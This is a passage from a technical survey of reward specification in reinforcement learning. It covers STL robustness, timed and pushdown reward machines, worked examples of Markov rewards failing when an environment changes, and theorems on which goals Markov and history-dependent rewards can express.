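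Task completion is also a graded score. On the cart-pole task, it is the average of two quantities that the graded monitor uses, "balanced" and "at the goal". A higher score therefore doesn't show that the agent satisfied the formula more often.

### Robustness against satisfaction probability

An agent that maximises expected robustness can satisfy the formula less often than it could. Suppose the delivery robot must always stay more than 0.5 metres from the walls. The robustness ρ of a trip is the robot's smallest distance from a wall, minus 0.5. In the corridor the robot never comes closer than 0.7 metres, so ρ = 0.2 on every trip. The other route leads through a hall whose main door is open 40% of the time. When the door is open, the smallest distance is 2.5 metres and ρ = 2. When it is closed, the robot takes a side passage, where it passes 0.2 metres from the wall and ρ = −0.3. The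 agent chooses the hall because its expected robustness is 0.62, although the robot satisfies the formula on only 40% of trips there and on every trip through the corridor.

The robot satisfies the rule with probability 1 in the corridor and 0.4 in the hall. But the hall's expected robustness is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.62, about three times the corridor's. A robot trained to maximise expected robustness therefore takes the hall and breaks the rule on 60% of trips. It would choose the corridor only if the door were open less than about 22% of the time.

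When robustness is averaged over trajectories, a large margin on one can make up for a violation on another. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) gives this as its reason for maximising the probability of satisfaction, whereas Li and colleagues maximised expected robustness. Positive robustness guarantees that a single trajectory satisfies the formula, but a positive average does not guarantee that every trajectory does. Without randomness the problem disappears, because if some policy achieves positive robustness, the policy with the highest robustness also satisfies the formula.

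Capping robustness at 0.2 helps, because it lowers the hall's expected value to −0.1, below the corridor's. In the extreme case, where every positive value becomes 1 and every negative value becomes 0, the expected value is exactly the satisfaction probability, but this brings back the sparse reward that robustness was meant to fix.

Robustness also depends on units. If the robot must keep its distance *and* keep its battery above 20%, the minimum compares metres with percentage points. Measuring the distance in centimetres can change which of the two is smaller, and therefore which policy is best, even though the same trajectories satisfy the formula. Scaling everything to between 0 and 1 still requires someone to pick the scales. So using robustness requires some of the tuning that logical specifications were meant to avoid.

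### Deadlines and clocks

LTL can express a deadline only by counting steps, for example with nested "next" operators. In geometric and discounted temporal logics, late success counts for less. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to the reward machine, each of which stores the time since its last reset. A transition can reset clocks and can have a guard, which is a condition such as "clock y reads at most 14". The agent chooses how long to wait as well as what to do. In one task, a taxi must pick up a passenger by a deadline while pausing before each move, as in heavy traffic.

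Clock readings have no upper limit, but a machine whose largest constant is 10 behaves the same at 11 as at 500. With whole-number time, it therefore needs only 12 readings, 0 to 10 and "more than 10". The coffee task had 200 pairs of cell and machine state in which the agent has to decide. One such clock raises that to 2,400 combinations, and a second to 28,800. Pairing each of the four moves with a waiting time from 0 to 10 also gives 44 actions, so even with one clock a table of values grows from 800 entries to 105,600. An ordinary reward machine could track the same time with a separate state for each reading, so whole-number clocks are mainly a more compact notation.

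Continuous time is harder, and an optimal policy may not exist. Roy and colleagues give an example in which the agent must wait for some positive amount of time, but every moment of waiting reduces its return. Waiting 0.1 time units yields a return of about 11.13, and shorter waits bring the return closer to 11.3 without reaching it. If the agent can wait only whole units, its return is negative.

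To keep the state space finite, they group clock readings that satisfy the same guards, both now and after the same further wait. Within each group, they consider only waits that bring the clocks very close to whole numbers, because the best returns tend to occur there. Q-learning on this reduced problem comes as close as desired to the best return, but the theorem covers only episodes of bounded length and only some discount factor close enough to 1, which may not be the γ a designer has chosen.

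For one taxi task with 500 environment states and a six-state machine, the product has 51,000 states in whole-number time, of which the agent visited only 1,050 in about 3 minutes of training. In continuous time it has 1,402,500 states, and the agent visited 3,148 in about 6 minutes. In another task with three timing constraints, an agent rewarded only at the end failed to learn reliably, while one that also received intermediate rewards succeeded. Both agents had the same clocks, so the intermediate rewards explain the difference. Unlike potential-based shaping, such rewards are not guaranteed in general to leave the best policy unchanged.

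Two papers from 2026 combine reward machines with STL. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use STL formulas as the events that trigger a machine's transitions. The final robustness is unknown during an episode, so they compute an interval that must contain it. In the example with readings 11, 6 and 7, the final robustness must lie between 1 and 2.5 after the first two readings, where 2.5 is the robustness at the centre of the region. They prefer events with short horizons because the intervals are often uninformative for formulas that span a whole episode.

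In one of their tasks, a cart balancing a pole had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. Some agents settled on the left, where they already earned a modest reward. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues wrote an STL formula for being stuck there for 300 steps and ended the episode whenever it became true. The agent then learned the full task in all ten training runs. In a second task, fetching a key and opening a door on a 12 × 12 grid, their agent averaged a reward of 0.979, against 0.197 for a standard algorithm, PPO. On a 7 × 7 grid, both averaged 0.97. PPO had neither the machine's state nor the STL events, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. To save memory, the method gives the agent the machine state and sometimes current robustness values, but not the full recent history. In general, this information doesn't determine when a timed event will next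 occur, so the reward may not be fully Markovian.

Bozkurt and colleagues address that problem. Under the rule "whenever the robot leaves the target region, it must return within 1 time unit", the robot may leave again while an earlier deadline is still running, so one clock isn't enough. Their machine starts a new copy of itself, with its own clock, each time a deadline begins. It keeps the copies in a memory list and divides a total weight of 1 among them. The reward at each step is proportional to the total weight of the copies in accepting states. The list grows with the number of pending deadlines instead of the length of the trajectory, but it has no upper limit. In practice they cap it at 50 entries and discard the weight of any new entry beyond that.

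They prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But a return of 1 requires the full reward at every step, so the theorem doesn't cover "eventually reach the target" when the robot starts somewhere else. Returns below 1 are hard to interpret. A robot that misses one deadline has permanently violated the rule, yet it loses only the weight on that deadline and keeps collecting rewards on the rest. Each new deadline gets half of the weight remaining after the earlier ones. The robot therefore loses half the total if it misses the first deadline, but a quarter or less if it has already come back on time and misses a later one.

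The experiments covered five simulated control environments, from the cart and pole to a robotic hand. When the agent had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each target, the new method reached optimal or near-optimal satisfaction rates. Agents trained on robustness, with either past readings or a recurrent network, did much worse than they had without the deadline. The new method differs from these agents in both reward and memory, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Bozkurt and colleagues used the same formula in all five environments, but only after rescaling the position signal for each one.

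### Objects and data

A warehouse robot might have to pick up box H123, provided that it is within reach and weighs less than 10. With propositional logic, a programmer writes code to decide when "at the right box" is true, and changes it for the next box. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, put the condition itself into the formula:

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ id = H123 ∧ weight < 10

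Here (x, y) is the robot's position, (x₀, y₀) is the box's position, and r is the reach. An off-the-shelf SMT solver, a program that handles logic combined with arithmetic and other data types, evaluates the condition. A new task then needs only a new formula or new constants.

The full logic also has quantifiers ("there is a box such that…") and can compare a variable's current value with its value at the next step. These features can make questions about a formula undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them in every case. Olivieri and colleagues therefore use only a fragment that translates into an ordinary finite automaton. Any remaining undecidability comes from the chosen theory of data, such as arithmetic. The automaton has no more memory than before. The fragment improves the labelling function by making it a readable part of the specification, although someone must still supply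 the positions and weights.

Rewards remain sparse, so the method combines CRM with hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts. If the robot carries a box to the wrong place, the agent also learns from the attempt as if that place had been the goal. This relabelling is possible because the formula states the goal as coordinates that the algorithm can replace, rather than as a bare proposition such as "at the goal". Olivieri and colleagues found that the combination outperformed CRM alone in continuous-control tasks with complex goals.

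### Counting without a limit

Suppose a robot can collect any number of cups and earns a reward once it has returned the same number. A machine with five states can't express this. The robot may have taken 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 cups, so at least two of these six cases, say 2 and 4, must share a state. If the robot then returns two cups, the machine ends up in the same state and gives the same reward in both cases, though in one of them two cups are still missing. The same argument works for any finite number of states.

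A pushdown reward machine adds a stack, a list in which the machine can read, add or remove only the top item. The machine adds a marker for every cup taken, removes one for every cup returned, and gives the reward when the stack is empty. A stack also preserves order. If the robot must close doors in the reverse of the order it opened them, the machine puts each door's name on the stack as it opens and checks the top name whenever a door closes. A related design is the counting reward automaton, which Adalat and Belardinelli list among recent extensions of reward machines.

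The reward is Markovian again if the agent sees the environment's state, the machine state and the entire stack. But there are infinitely many possible stacks, so the product state space is infinite even on a small grid, and the standard convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning no longer applies. Showing the agent only the top few stack items makes its input finite but may lead to a worse policy. In the cup example, the markers are identical, so an agent that sees only the top one can't tell whether it has one cup left to return or fifty, which matters if, for example, it has to decide whether to recharge first. If episodes have a fixed maximum length, the count is also limited, and a large enough finite machine can track it. With at most one cup per step and 500 steps, the machine needs no more than 501 counting states.

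## Worked examples of rewards that fail when the environment changes

The claim that numerical rewards need retuning when the environment changes rests largely on small constructed examples. In one, a slip becomes more likely, and in another, a charging point disappears. Each change makes a reward that used to produce the right behaviour produce the wrong one, and adding a little memory corrects the problem.

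### A slip probability that defeats every penalty

Littman and colleagues give an agent two actions in its starting state. Action a₁ takes it through a bad state, b₁, for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ takes it to a harmless state and then to the goal with probability 1 − p. With probability p, the agent instead slips into a different bad state, b₂, and stays there forever. A bad state could be a collision with a wall or a table.

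The task is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal without first entering a bad state, written ¬bad U goal in LTL. Action a₁ never achieves this and a₂ achieves it with probability 1 − p, so a₂ is the right choice for every p below 1.

Now suppose the designer tries to get this behaviour from a Markov reward. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. Under a₁, the agent pays the penalty at once and reaches the goal one step later:

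V(a₁) = γ − r = 0.8 − r

Under a₂, it either reaches the goal on the second step or pays the penalty at every step forever. The endless penalty adds up to r/(1 − γ), or 5r here:

V(a₂) = (1 − p)γ − pr/(1 − γ) = 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr

Of the two, a₂ has the higher value exactly when r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. If p = 0.1, r must be above 0.16.

A designer who tests the agent at p = 0.1 might settle on r = 0.2. The agent then chooses a₂, but only narrowly, because a₂ has a value of 0.62 and a₁ has a value of 0.60. It switches to a₁ once p exceeds 1/9. If the floor gets slightly more slippery and p rises to 0.12, the value of a₂ falls to 0.584 and the agent's satisfaction probability drops to 0, although a₂ would still have succeeded 88% of the time.

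A larger penalty raises the value of p at which the agent switches to a₁, but only slightly. With r = 1 the agent chooses correctly up to p ≈ 0.172, and with r = 100 up to p ≈ 0.1997. From p = 0.2 upward, no positive r works. For a given r, the expected penalty depends only on the expected discounted number of steps in bad states, which is 1 for a₁ and 5p for a₂. These are equal at p = 0.2. Above that, a₂ leads to more bad steps on average and reaches the goal less often, so a₁ has the higher expected return. Changing the goal reward doesn't help either, because only its ratio to the penalty matters.

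Littman and colleagues illustrate this with p = 0.3, and note in a footnote that a negative r would technically work if it were below −0.48. But then the agent would be rewarded for being in bad states, and it would choose a₂ partly because it might get stuck in one.

The limit of 0.2 comes from the discount factor, since a positive penalty can work only if p is below 1 − γ. Raising γ lowers this limit because the agent's endless stay in b₂ then counts for more. With γ = 0.99, no penalty works once the slip probability reaches 1%. With γ = 0.5, any penalty above 0.375 is enough at p = 0.3. The designer could make the reward work again by lowering γ, but that is also retuning.

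### One bit of memory

The repair is to record whether the agent has entered a bad state yet, and to pay the goal reward only if it hasn't. The designer doesn't need a penalty at all. The value of a₁ becomes 0 and that of a₂ becomes 0.8(1 − p), so a₂ comes out ahead for every p below 1. (The preprint by Littman and colleagues names a₁ as the resulting choice, but its own argument requires a₂.)

It matters what the bit is used for. Littman and colleagues describe the repair as a penalty for the first encounter with a bad state and no further penalty after it. On its own, this isn't enough. If the agent can still collect the goal reward afterwards, then V(a₁) = 0.8 − r and V(a₂) = 0.8(1 − p) − pr, so r must be above 0.8p/(1 − p). Some penalty works for each p, but no single penalty works for all of them:

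| Slip probability p | Penalty needed if it applies at every bad step | Penalty needed if it applies once | Penalty needed if a bad state forfeits the goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | above 0.053 | above 0.042 | none |
| 0.10 | above 0.16 | above 0.089 | none |
| 0.15 | above 0.48 | above 0.141 | none |
| 0.19 | above 3.04 | above 0.188 | none |
| 0.30 | no positive penalty works | above 0.343 | none |
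| 0.90 | no positive penalty works | above 7.2 | none |

In the same preprint's formal construction, an agent that enters a bad state does forfeit the goal reward. The construction translates the formula, written in a variant of LTL whose operators expire at random, into a small machine with an accepting and a rejecting state. Entering a bad state leads to the rejecting state, which the agent can't leave, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the accepting state.

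Memory works so well here partly because the wrong action cannot succeed. When two routes can both succeed, discounting can still rank them wrongly. The delivery robot, for example, had all the memory its task required but still preferred the short, risky route to the safer detour.

### A missing charging point

In the other example, an algorithm infers the reward from demonstrations, so nobody sets it by hand. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, argue that logical specifications carry over to new environments more readily than numerical rewards do. The version published in 2018 supports this with the example of a robot on a grid of tiles. The robot has to recharge on a yellow tile and stay off the red tiles, which are lava.

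The algorithm assigns a number to each tile. With γ = 0.69, a robot that maximises the discounted sum of these numbers recharges and avoids the lava. But when Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues remove the charging tile in the top left corner, the same reward leads the robot into the lava. The lava is a shortcut to another charging station, as Vazquez-Chanlatte explains in his doctoral thesis, *Specifications from Demonstrations* (2022).

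Some invented round numbers make the mechanism clear. Suppose that charging is worth 1 and ends the trip, that a lava tile costs 0.2, and that the robot has three possible routes:

| Route | Steps | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| To the near charger | 2 | 0.69 |
| To the far charger, with lava on the second step | 3 | 0.69² − 0.69 × 0.2 ≈ 0.338 |
| To the far charger, around the lava | 7 | 0.69⁶ ≈ 0.108 |

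At first the robot goes to the near charger, which has the highest value. Once that charger is gone, the lava route has the highest value, about three times that of the safe detour. The lava route always had a higher value than the detour, but this didn't affect the robot's behaviour while the near charger was available.

With these numbers, a lava penalty above about 0.53 would keep the robot on the detour. But before the change, a robot starting from this cell would have gone to the near charger under any penalty, including 0. An algorithm therefore could not learn from that optimal route whether 0.2 was enough, though it might from demonstrations that start in other cells.

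Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that a new discount factor could also repair the behaviour. With the numbers above, the designer could raise γ past about 0.94, so that the longer trip costs less. The slip example at p = 0.3 needs the opposite change, to a γ below 0.7. So there is no safe general rule about how patient to make an agent. (The thesis describes 0.69 as the probability that the episode ends at each step, which would correspond to a discount factor of 0.31. The invented robot enters the lava in that case too.)

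The logical specification for this task is "never on red so far, and on yellow at least once". The near route and the detour satisfy it, but the lava route does not. When the near charger disappears, a robot that maximises the probability of satisfying the specification takes the detour, and nobody has to adjust a penalty.

However, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues consider only specifications over a fixed number of steps, and that number is also a parameter. If the robot had to recharge within five steps, the near charger would satisfy the specification but neither of the remaining routes would. Both would score 0, so the robot would have no reason to stay out of the lava. The 2017 paper similarly acknowledges that a surveillance specification learned on a slow vehicle can transfer to a faster one, but with "some parametric adjustment".

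The two examples also change different things. The slip example changes only the transition probabilities P. Removing a charging tile doesn't affect how the robot moves, but it changes the labelling function, since a cell that used to count as "charger" no longer does. Putting a wall around the near charger would change P instead, and the lava route would still come first for the same reason. The charger example is therefore relevant to changes in P, although its original form tests a change in the labelling function.

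### Whether the state description is to blame

An obvious objection is that both examples just use poor descriptions of the state. A robot that has already hit a table is in a different situation from one that hasn't, and the state should record that. In the slip example, the designer could add a flag for "has been in a bad state", or make bad states absorbing, so the agent never leaves them and never reaches the goal. Real lava would presumably trap a robot this way. If the lava tile ends the trip, the shortcut is worth −0.138 and the robot takes the detour.

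After either repair, an ordinary Markov reward produces the right behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) likewise assumes that someone has found an appropriate way to describe states of affairs when it argues for studying Markov rewards.

This is true, but the flag is the automaton's memory. The automaton for ¬bad U goal has three states, which we can call "undecided", "succeeded" and "failed". The flag distinguishes "undecided" from "failed", and an absorbing bad state corresponds to "failed". A designer who adds either one has built the product MDP by hand. Vazquez-Chanlatte, who advocates specifications, calls them a class of "sparse memory augmented rewards".

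The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Littman and colleagues call rewards an excellent way of *controlling* an agent, and their method ends with an agent maximising a reward, but they object to asking people to write that reward directly.

Still, part of the objection survives. Neither example shows a limit on what an agent can do by maximising rewards. They show a limit on rewards defined over a particular set of states, and the slip example doesn't quite show even that. Littman and colleagues say that at p = 0.3 it is impossible to find a reward function that makes the desired behaviour optimal. This holds if every bad state must have the same penalty. But a Markov reward can treat b₁ and b₂ differently. With a penalty of 1 in b₁ and none in b₂, the values are

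V(a₁) = 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and V(a₂) = 0.8(1 − p),

so a₂ wins for every p, without any memory. The trick works because only a₁ leads to b₁, so the state itself gives away what the agent did. It also depends on the designer knowing the layout. A rule about "bad states" carries over to another building, whereas a rule about b₁ doesn't. But if only the slip probability changes, a rule about b₁ is good enough.

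A different task from the same preprint is a better example of why memory is useful. On a grid of 25 cells, the agent must reach a red cell without touching a blue one, and then go to a green cell, crossing blue freely if it likes. In one layout, a row of blue cells partly separates red from green. The best policy goes around the row on the way to red and straight through it on the way to green. A fixed penalty on blue cells can't produce this policy, because it applies both before and after the visit to red. Red and green also both need a positive reward, so an agent without memory could reasonably stop at either. Combining the grid with the machine for the formula gives only 98 states, which is easily manageable.

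For a simple rule such as "don't hit anything on the way", most designers would think of the flag themselves, so logic saves them little work. Logic is more useful when several rules interact and it is harder to see what the agent must remember, because translating the rules into an automaton works this out mechanically.

Enlarging the state is the more general solution, and automata are one good way to do it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes algorithms that let an agent learn what to add to its state when it doesn't know the conditions for the reward in advance. The added memory can also be a number instead of a flag. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) deals with objectives that have different discount factors. If one objective uses 0.9 and another 0.99, the weight of the second relative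 to the first grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step, or about 2.6 over ten steps. The agent can track this with one running number per objective.

### How common such failures are

The arithmetic proves that these failures can happen but not that they are common, since Littman and colleagues chose the numbers to produce a failure. They say the problem also occurs in large state spaces but give no data for this.

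Anonymous NIPS referees made similar criticisms of the recharge example when reviewing the paper's later version, *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018). One called the problem toy-sized and doubted whether the method would extend to larger ones. Another found the theory strong but the experimental support weak, though this referee raised the paper's score after the authors supplied missing details.

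Some broader evidence suggests that hand-written rewards are often flawed. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to driving and developed eight sanity checks for reward functions. One check, which resembles the slip calculation, finds the level of risk at which two options are equally good under the reward function and compares it with the risk that people would accept. In the slip example, a penalty of 0.2 makes the agent indifferent at p = 1/9, a threshold that a designer is unlikely to have chosen deliberately. For a car, the same method gives the crash probability below which the reward function favours the riskier option.

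Most of the driving rewards failed the tests in the first three checks, and on some tests all of them failed. Knox and colleagues also judged that 13 of the 19 publications rewarded rules of thumb about how to drive, instead of only the outcomes that matter. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically. A rule of thumb like this may do no harm in the traffic the designer had in mind but go wrong in other traffic, roughly as the lava penalty did.

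But Knox and colleagues examined the reward functions as written. They did not measure what happens to trained agents when P changes, or test whether logical specifications would have done better. A specification that forbade changing lanes would be just as bad as the penalty. Vazquez-Chanlatte concedes that it is still possible, "if not inevitable", to specify the wrong behaviour in logic.

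## Proofs of what Markov and history-dependent rewards can express

A few small examples can't establish which goals a reward function can represent in general. Many researchers have assumed that it can represent all of them. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions that someone's goals must meet for this to hold.

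### The axiom that Markov rewards need

They start from a designer's preferences between lotteries over trajectories. A lottery is a set of trajectories with probabilities, such as a 95% chance of a safe delivery and a 5% chance of a broken decoration. Running a policy in an environment always produces one. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for such preferences:

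- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery C, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of the two the designer prefers.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

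Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a trajectory utility u such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. A history-dependent reward can then give the agent u(h·t) − u(h) for making the transition t after the history h, where h·t means h followed by t. If u is set to 0 for the empty trajectory, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole trajectory. So the four axioms are enough for the reward hypothesis to hold if rewards may depend on the entire history.

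Markov rewards need a fifth, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery A with the transition t placed in front of every trajectory, and ∼ for "exactly as good as". For each t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

This is easier to read in terms of utilities, where it becomes

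u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

An earlier event can shrink the difference between two futures, even to zero, but it cannot reverse the difference or create one where there was none. Setting B to the empty trajectory gives u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), which is the usual recursion with u(t) as the reward for t. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so the five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward with a discount that may vary between transitions.

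The coffee task violates the fifth axiom. Let A be entering the office, B staying in the corridor, and t a visit to the coffee machine. On their own, A and B are both worth 0. After t, A is worth 1 and B is still worth 0. The difference in value between A and B is therefore 0 without the visit and 1 after it, and multiplying 0 by γ(t) cannot give 1.

Perhaps surprisingly, "reach the goal without entering a bad state first" passes. A bad state makes every future worth 0, which the axiom allows with γ(t) = 0. So a reward of 1 at the goal, with a discount of 0 at the goal and in bad states and 1 everywhere else, has the satisfaction probability as its expected sum. The slip example therefore needs no extra memory if the designer can vary the discount. (A discount of 0 amounts to ending the episode there, so this is the absorbing bad state again.)

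The preferences and the axioms don't involve the transition probabilities P, so when all five axioms hold, the same reward and discounts rank policies correctly in every environment with the same states and actions. For goals of this kind, a numerical reward can be reused across these environments just as a formula can.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to the axioms themselves, because completeness rules out goals involving values that nobody can compare, and independence rules out some attitudes to risk. The standard example of the second problem is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed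 from each option, so independence requires the same choice in both pairs. Bowling and colleagues reply that irrational behaviour doesn't show that people's goals are irrational. This is a fair reply to someone who considers the Allais choices a mistake, but not to someone who endorses them on reflection.

### Tasks as sets and rankings of policies

Abel and colleagues had approached the problem from the other end, by asking which behaviours a Markov reward can single out in a given environment. They consider three kinds of task:

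- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal, while every other policy does worse
- a ranking of policies, which may be partial
- a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, for tasks like "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least the subgoal within twenty"

They prove that each kind includes a task that, in some environment, no Markov reward can express. Their example has two states and asks the agent to choose a different action in each. No Markov reward can express the task of choosing the same action in both states either, and the proof takes only a few lines.

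Suppose a robot always passes two junctions, one after the other, and must turn the same way at both. It can go left twice (LL) or right twice (RR), but not LR or RL. Let x_L and x_R be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and y_L and y_R the discounted rewards at the second. The values of the four policies are

V(LL) = x_L + y_L  
V(RR) = x_R + y_R  
V(LR) = x_L + y_R  
V(RL) = x_R + y_L

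The values of the two good policies sum to x_L + x_R + y_L + y_R, and so do the values of the two bad ones. If each good policy had a higher value than each bad one, the good pair would have the larger sum, so no choice of rewards can rank both good policies above both bad ones.

A reward of 1 for each left turn, with no discounting, is enough if the designer only needs the robot to take one acceptable route, because the trained robot goes left twice. LL is worth 2, LR and RL are worth 1, and RR is worth 0, so RR ranks below both failures even though it is as acceptable as LL. If somebody locks the left-hand door at the first junction, the robot has to go right there, and it then turns left at the second junction to collect the reward. A robot trained to satisfy the formula (G left) ∨ (G right), with the turns as propositions, would go right both times.

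Turning left at the first junction makes left better at the second, and turning right makes right better. The earlier turn reverses a preference, which the temporal γ-indifference axiom forbids. Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reject it because the two policies produce identical trajectories, and it's hard to see why a designer would rank them differently.

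Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists. For each policy, the test computes the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The policy's value is the sum of each count times its reward, so it is linear in the rewards. The task then becomes a list of linear inequalities, and a linear program either finds rewards that satisfy them all or establishes that none exist. For a set of acceptable policies, it's enough to compare them with the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.

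The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the length of the task description, but that description can be enormous. Ranking every deterministic policy for a grid of 100 cells with four moves means ordering 4¹⁰⁰ policies, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The polynomial running time also depends on allowing any real number as a reward. If rewards must be 0 or 1, the problem for policy rankings becomes NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm.

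To see how often tasks fail the test, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the number rose when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. The failures therefore aren't confined to contrived cases, but this is weaker evidence about real tasks, since a designer doesn't pick acceptable policies at random.

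### One reward for several environments

The test takes P as an input because the visit counts depend on it. For a finite list of environments with the same states and actions, Abel and colleagues pool the inequalities from all of them and solve for a single reward. They also prove that a single reward may not exist even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

Their proof uses two environments. In both, the agent moves from the start to state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and the task is to take action a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. In the first environment, a₁ keeps the agent in its current state and a₂ moves it to the other, so an agent that does the task ends up in s₁ permanently. In the second, the effects are swapped, and the agent ends up in s₂. If the reward depends only on the state, it must be higher in s₁ than in s₂ in the first environment and lower in the second.

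Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. Their proof supports a weaker claim, because it assumes that the reward depends on the state alone. They only suspect that similar cases exist when the reward may also depend on the action. Their own example isn't such a case, since a reward of 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for the other, in both s₁ and s₂, works in both environments. Different theorems are needed to settle whether an ordinary r(s, a, s′) can work for *every* P when tasks are stated in logic.

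### Several objectives at once

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three classes of task that designers might want and require a reward to reproduce each task's entire ranking of policies.

In the multi-objective class, the agent receives several Markov rewards with the same discount factor, and a rule ranks policies by their expected returns. A single Markov reward can reproduce this ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does. It therefore cannot reproduce the rankings from most other rules, including strict priority (safety first, with speed only as a tie-breaker), meeting as many thresholds as possible, and maximising the lowest return.

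A robot serves one of two floors at each step and earns a reward of 1 for that floor, with γ = 0.9. Always serving floor 1 gives expected returns of (10, 0), always serving floor 2 gives (0, 10), and tossing a coin at every step gives (5, 5). If the goal is to maximise the worse-served floor's expected return, tossing a coin is the best of the three, because it gives that floor 5 rather than 0. But under any weighted sum of the two returns, tossing a coin has a value exactly halfway between those of the other two policies, so it can't beat both.

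History-dependent rewards can't express this rule either. Suppose the robot tosses the coin once and then serves the chosen floor forever. Its expected returns are again (5, 5), so the rule again ranks the single toss above both fixed choices. But any trajectory utility must value the single toss at the average of the two fixed choices, so it can't rank the toss above both. The rule therefore violates independence. A designer could instead reward each trajectory by its worse-served floor, but that is a different objective, under which the single toss scores 0. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one expected reward subject to a limit on another also violates independence.

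When the objectives have different discount factors, even a plain sum is beyond Markov rewards. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* illustrates this with an agent that either works or plays each day. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives:

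| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But the next day the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. The agent can avoid this by tracking the running weights described earlier. After one day, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while another day of play followed by work is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts working as planned.

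The general theorem adds two conditions to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Current preferences about later options must match the preferences held later, and two options that are equally good under every objective must be equally good under the combined objective. Under some technical assumptions, no Markovian combination of objectives satisfies all of this when discount factors can differ, but one exists when they are equal. The main objection is to the requirement of consistency over time, because it lets the initial preferences govern all later decisions. Silviu Pitis, the paper's author, thinks this is a strong reason not to insist on consistency over long periods, and proposes gradually reducing the influence of the original weights.

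### Attitudes to risk

Many people would take a return of 5 for certain over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher mean. The usual way to model this is to maximise the expected value of a concave function of the return, such as its square root. With the square root, the certain 5 scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66.

Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can do this if the discount factor is fixed and at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The square root of the return ranks trajectories in the same order as the return but isn't a linear function of it.

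The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state and every route ends, a designer can set the rewards to produce any function of the return. However, Skalse and Abate point out that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the resulting reward would not produce the same behaviour in another one.

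The fixed discount factor matters too. Suppose rewards are undiscounted and never negative, G is their total, and the designer maximises the expected value of 1 − e^(−αG), a standard risk-averse utility. Then

u(t·h) = (1 − e^(−αr(t))) + e^(−αr(t)) u(h),

which is a Markov reward with the discount γ(t) = e^(−αr(t)). Bowling and colleagues' definition allows this and Skalse and Abate's doesn't. It works because with exponential utility, the agent's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much reward it has already collected.

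Another way to express caution is to subtract a penalty for variance from the mean return. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the penalty is three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1, so the best policy has to remember the first reward.

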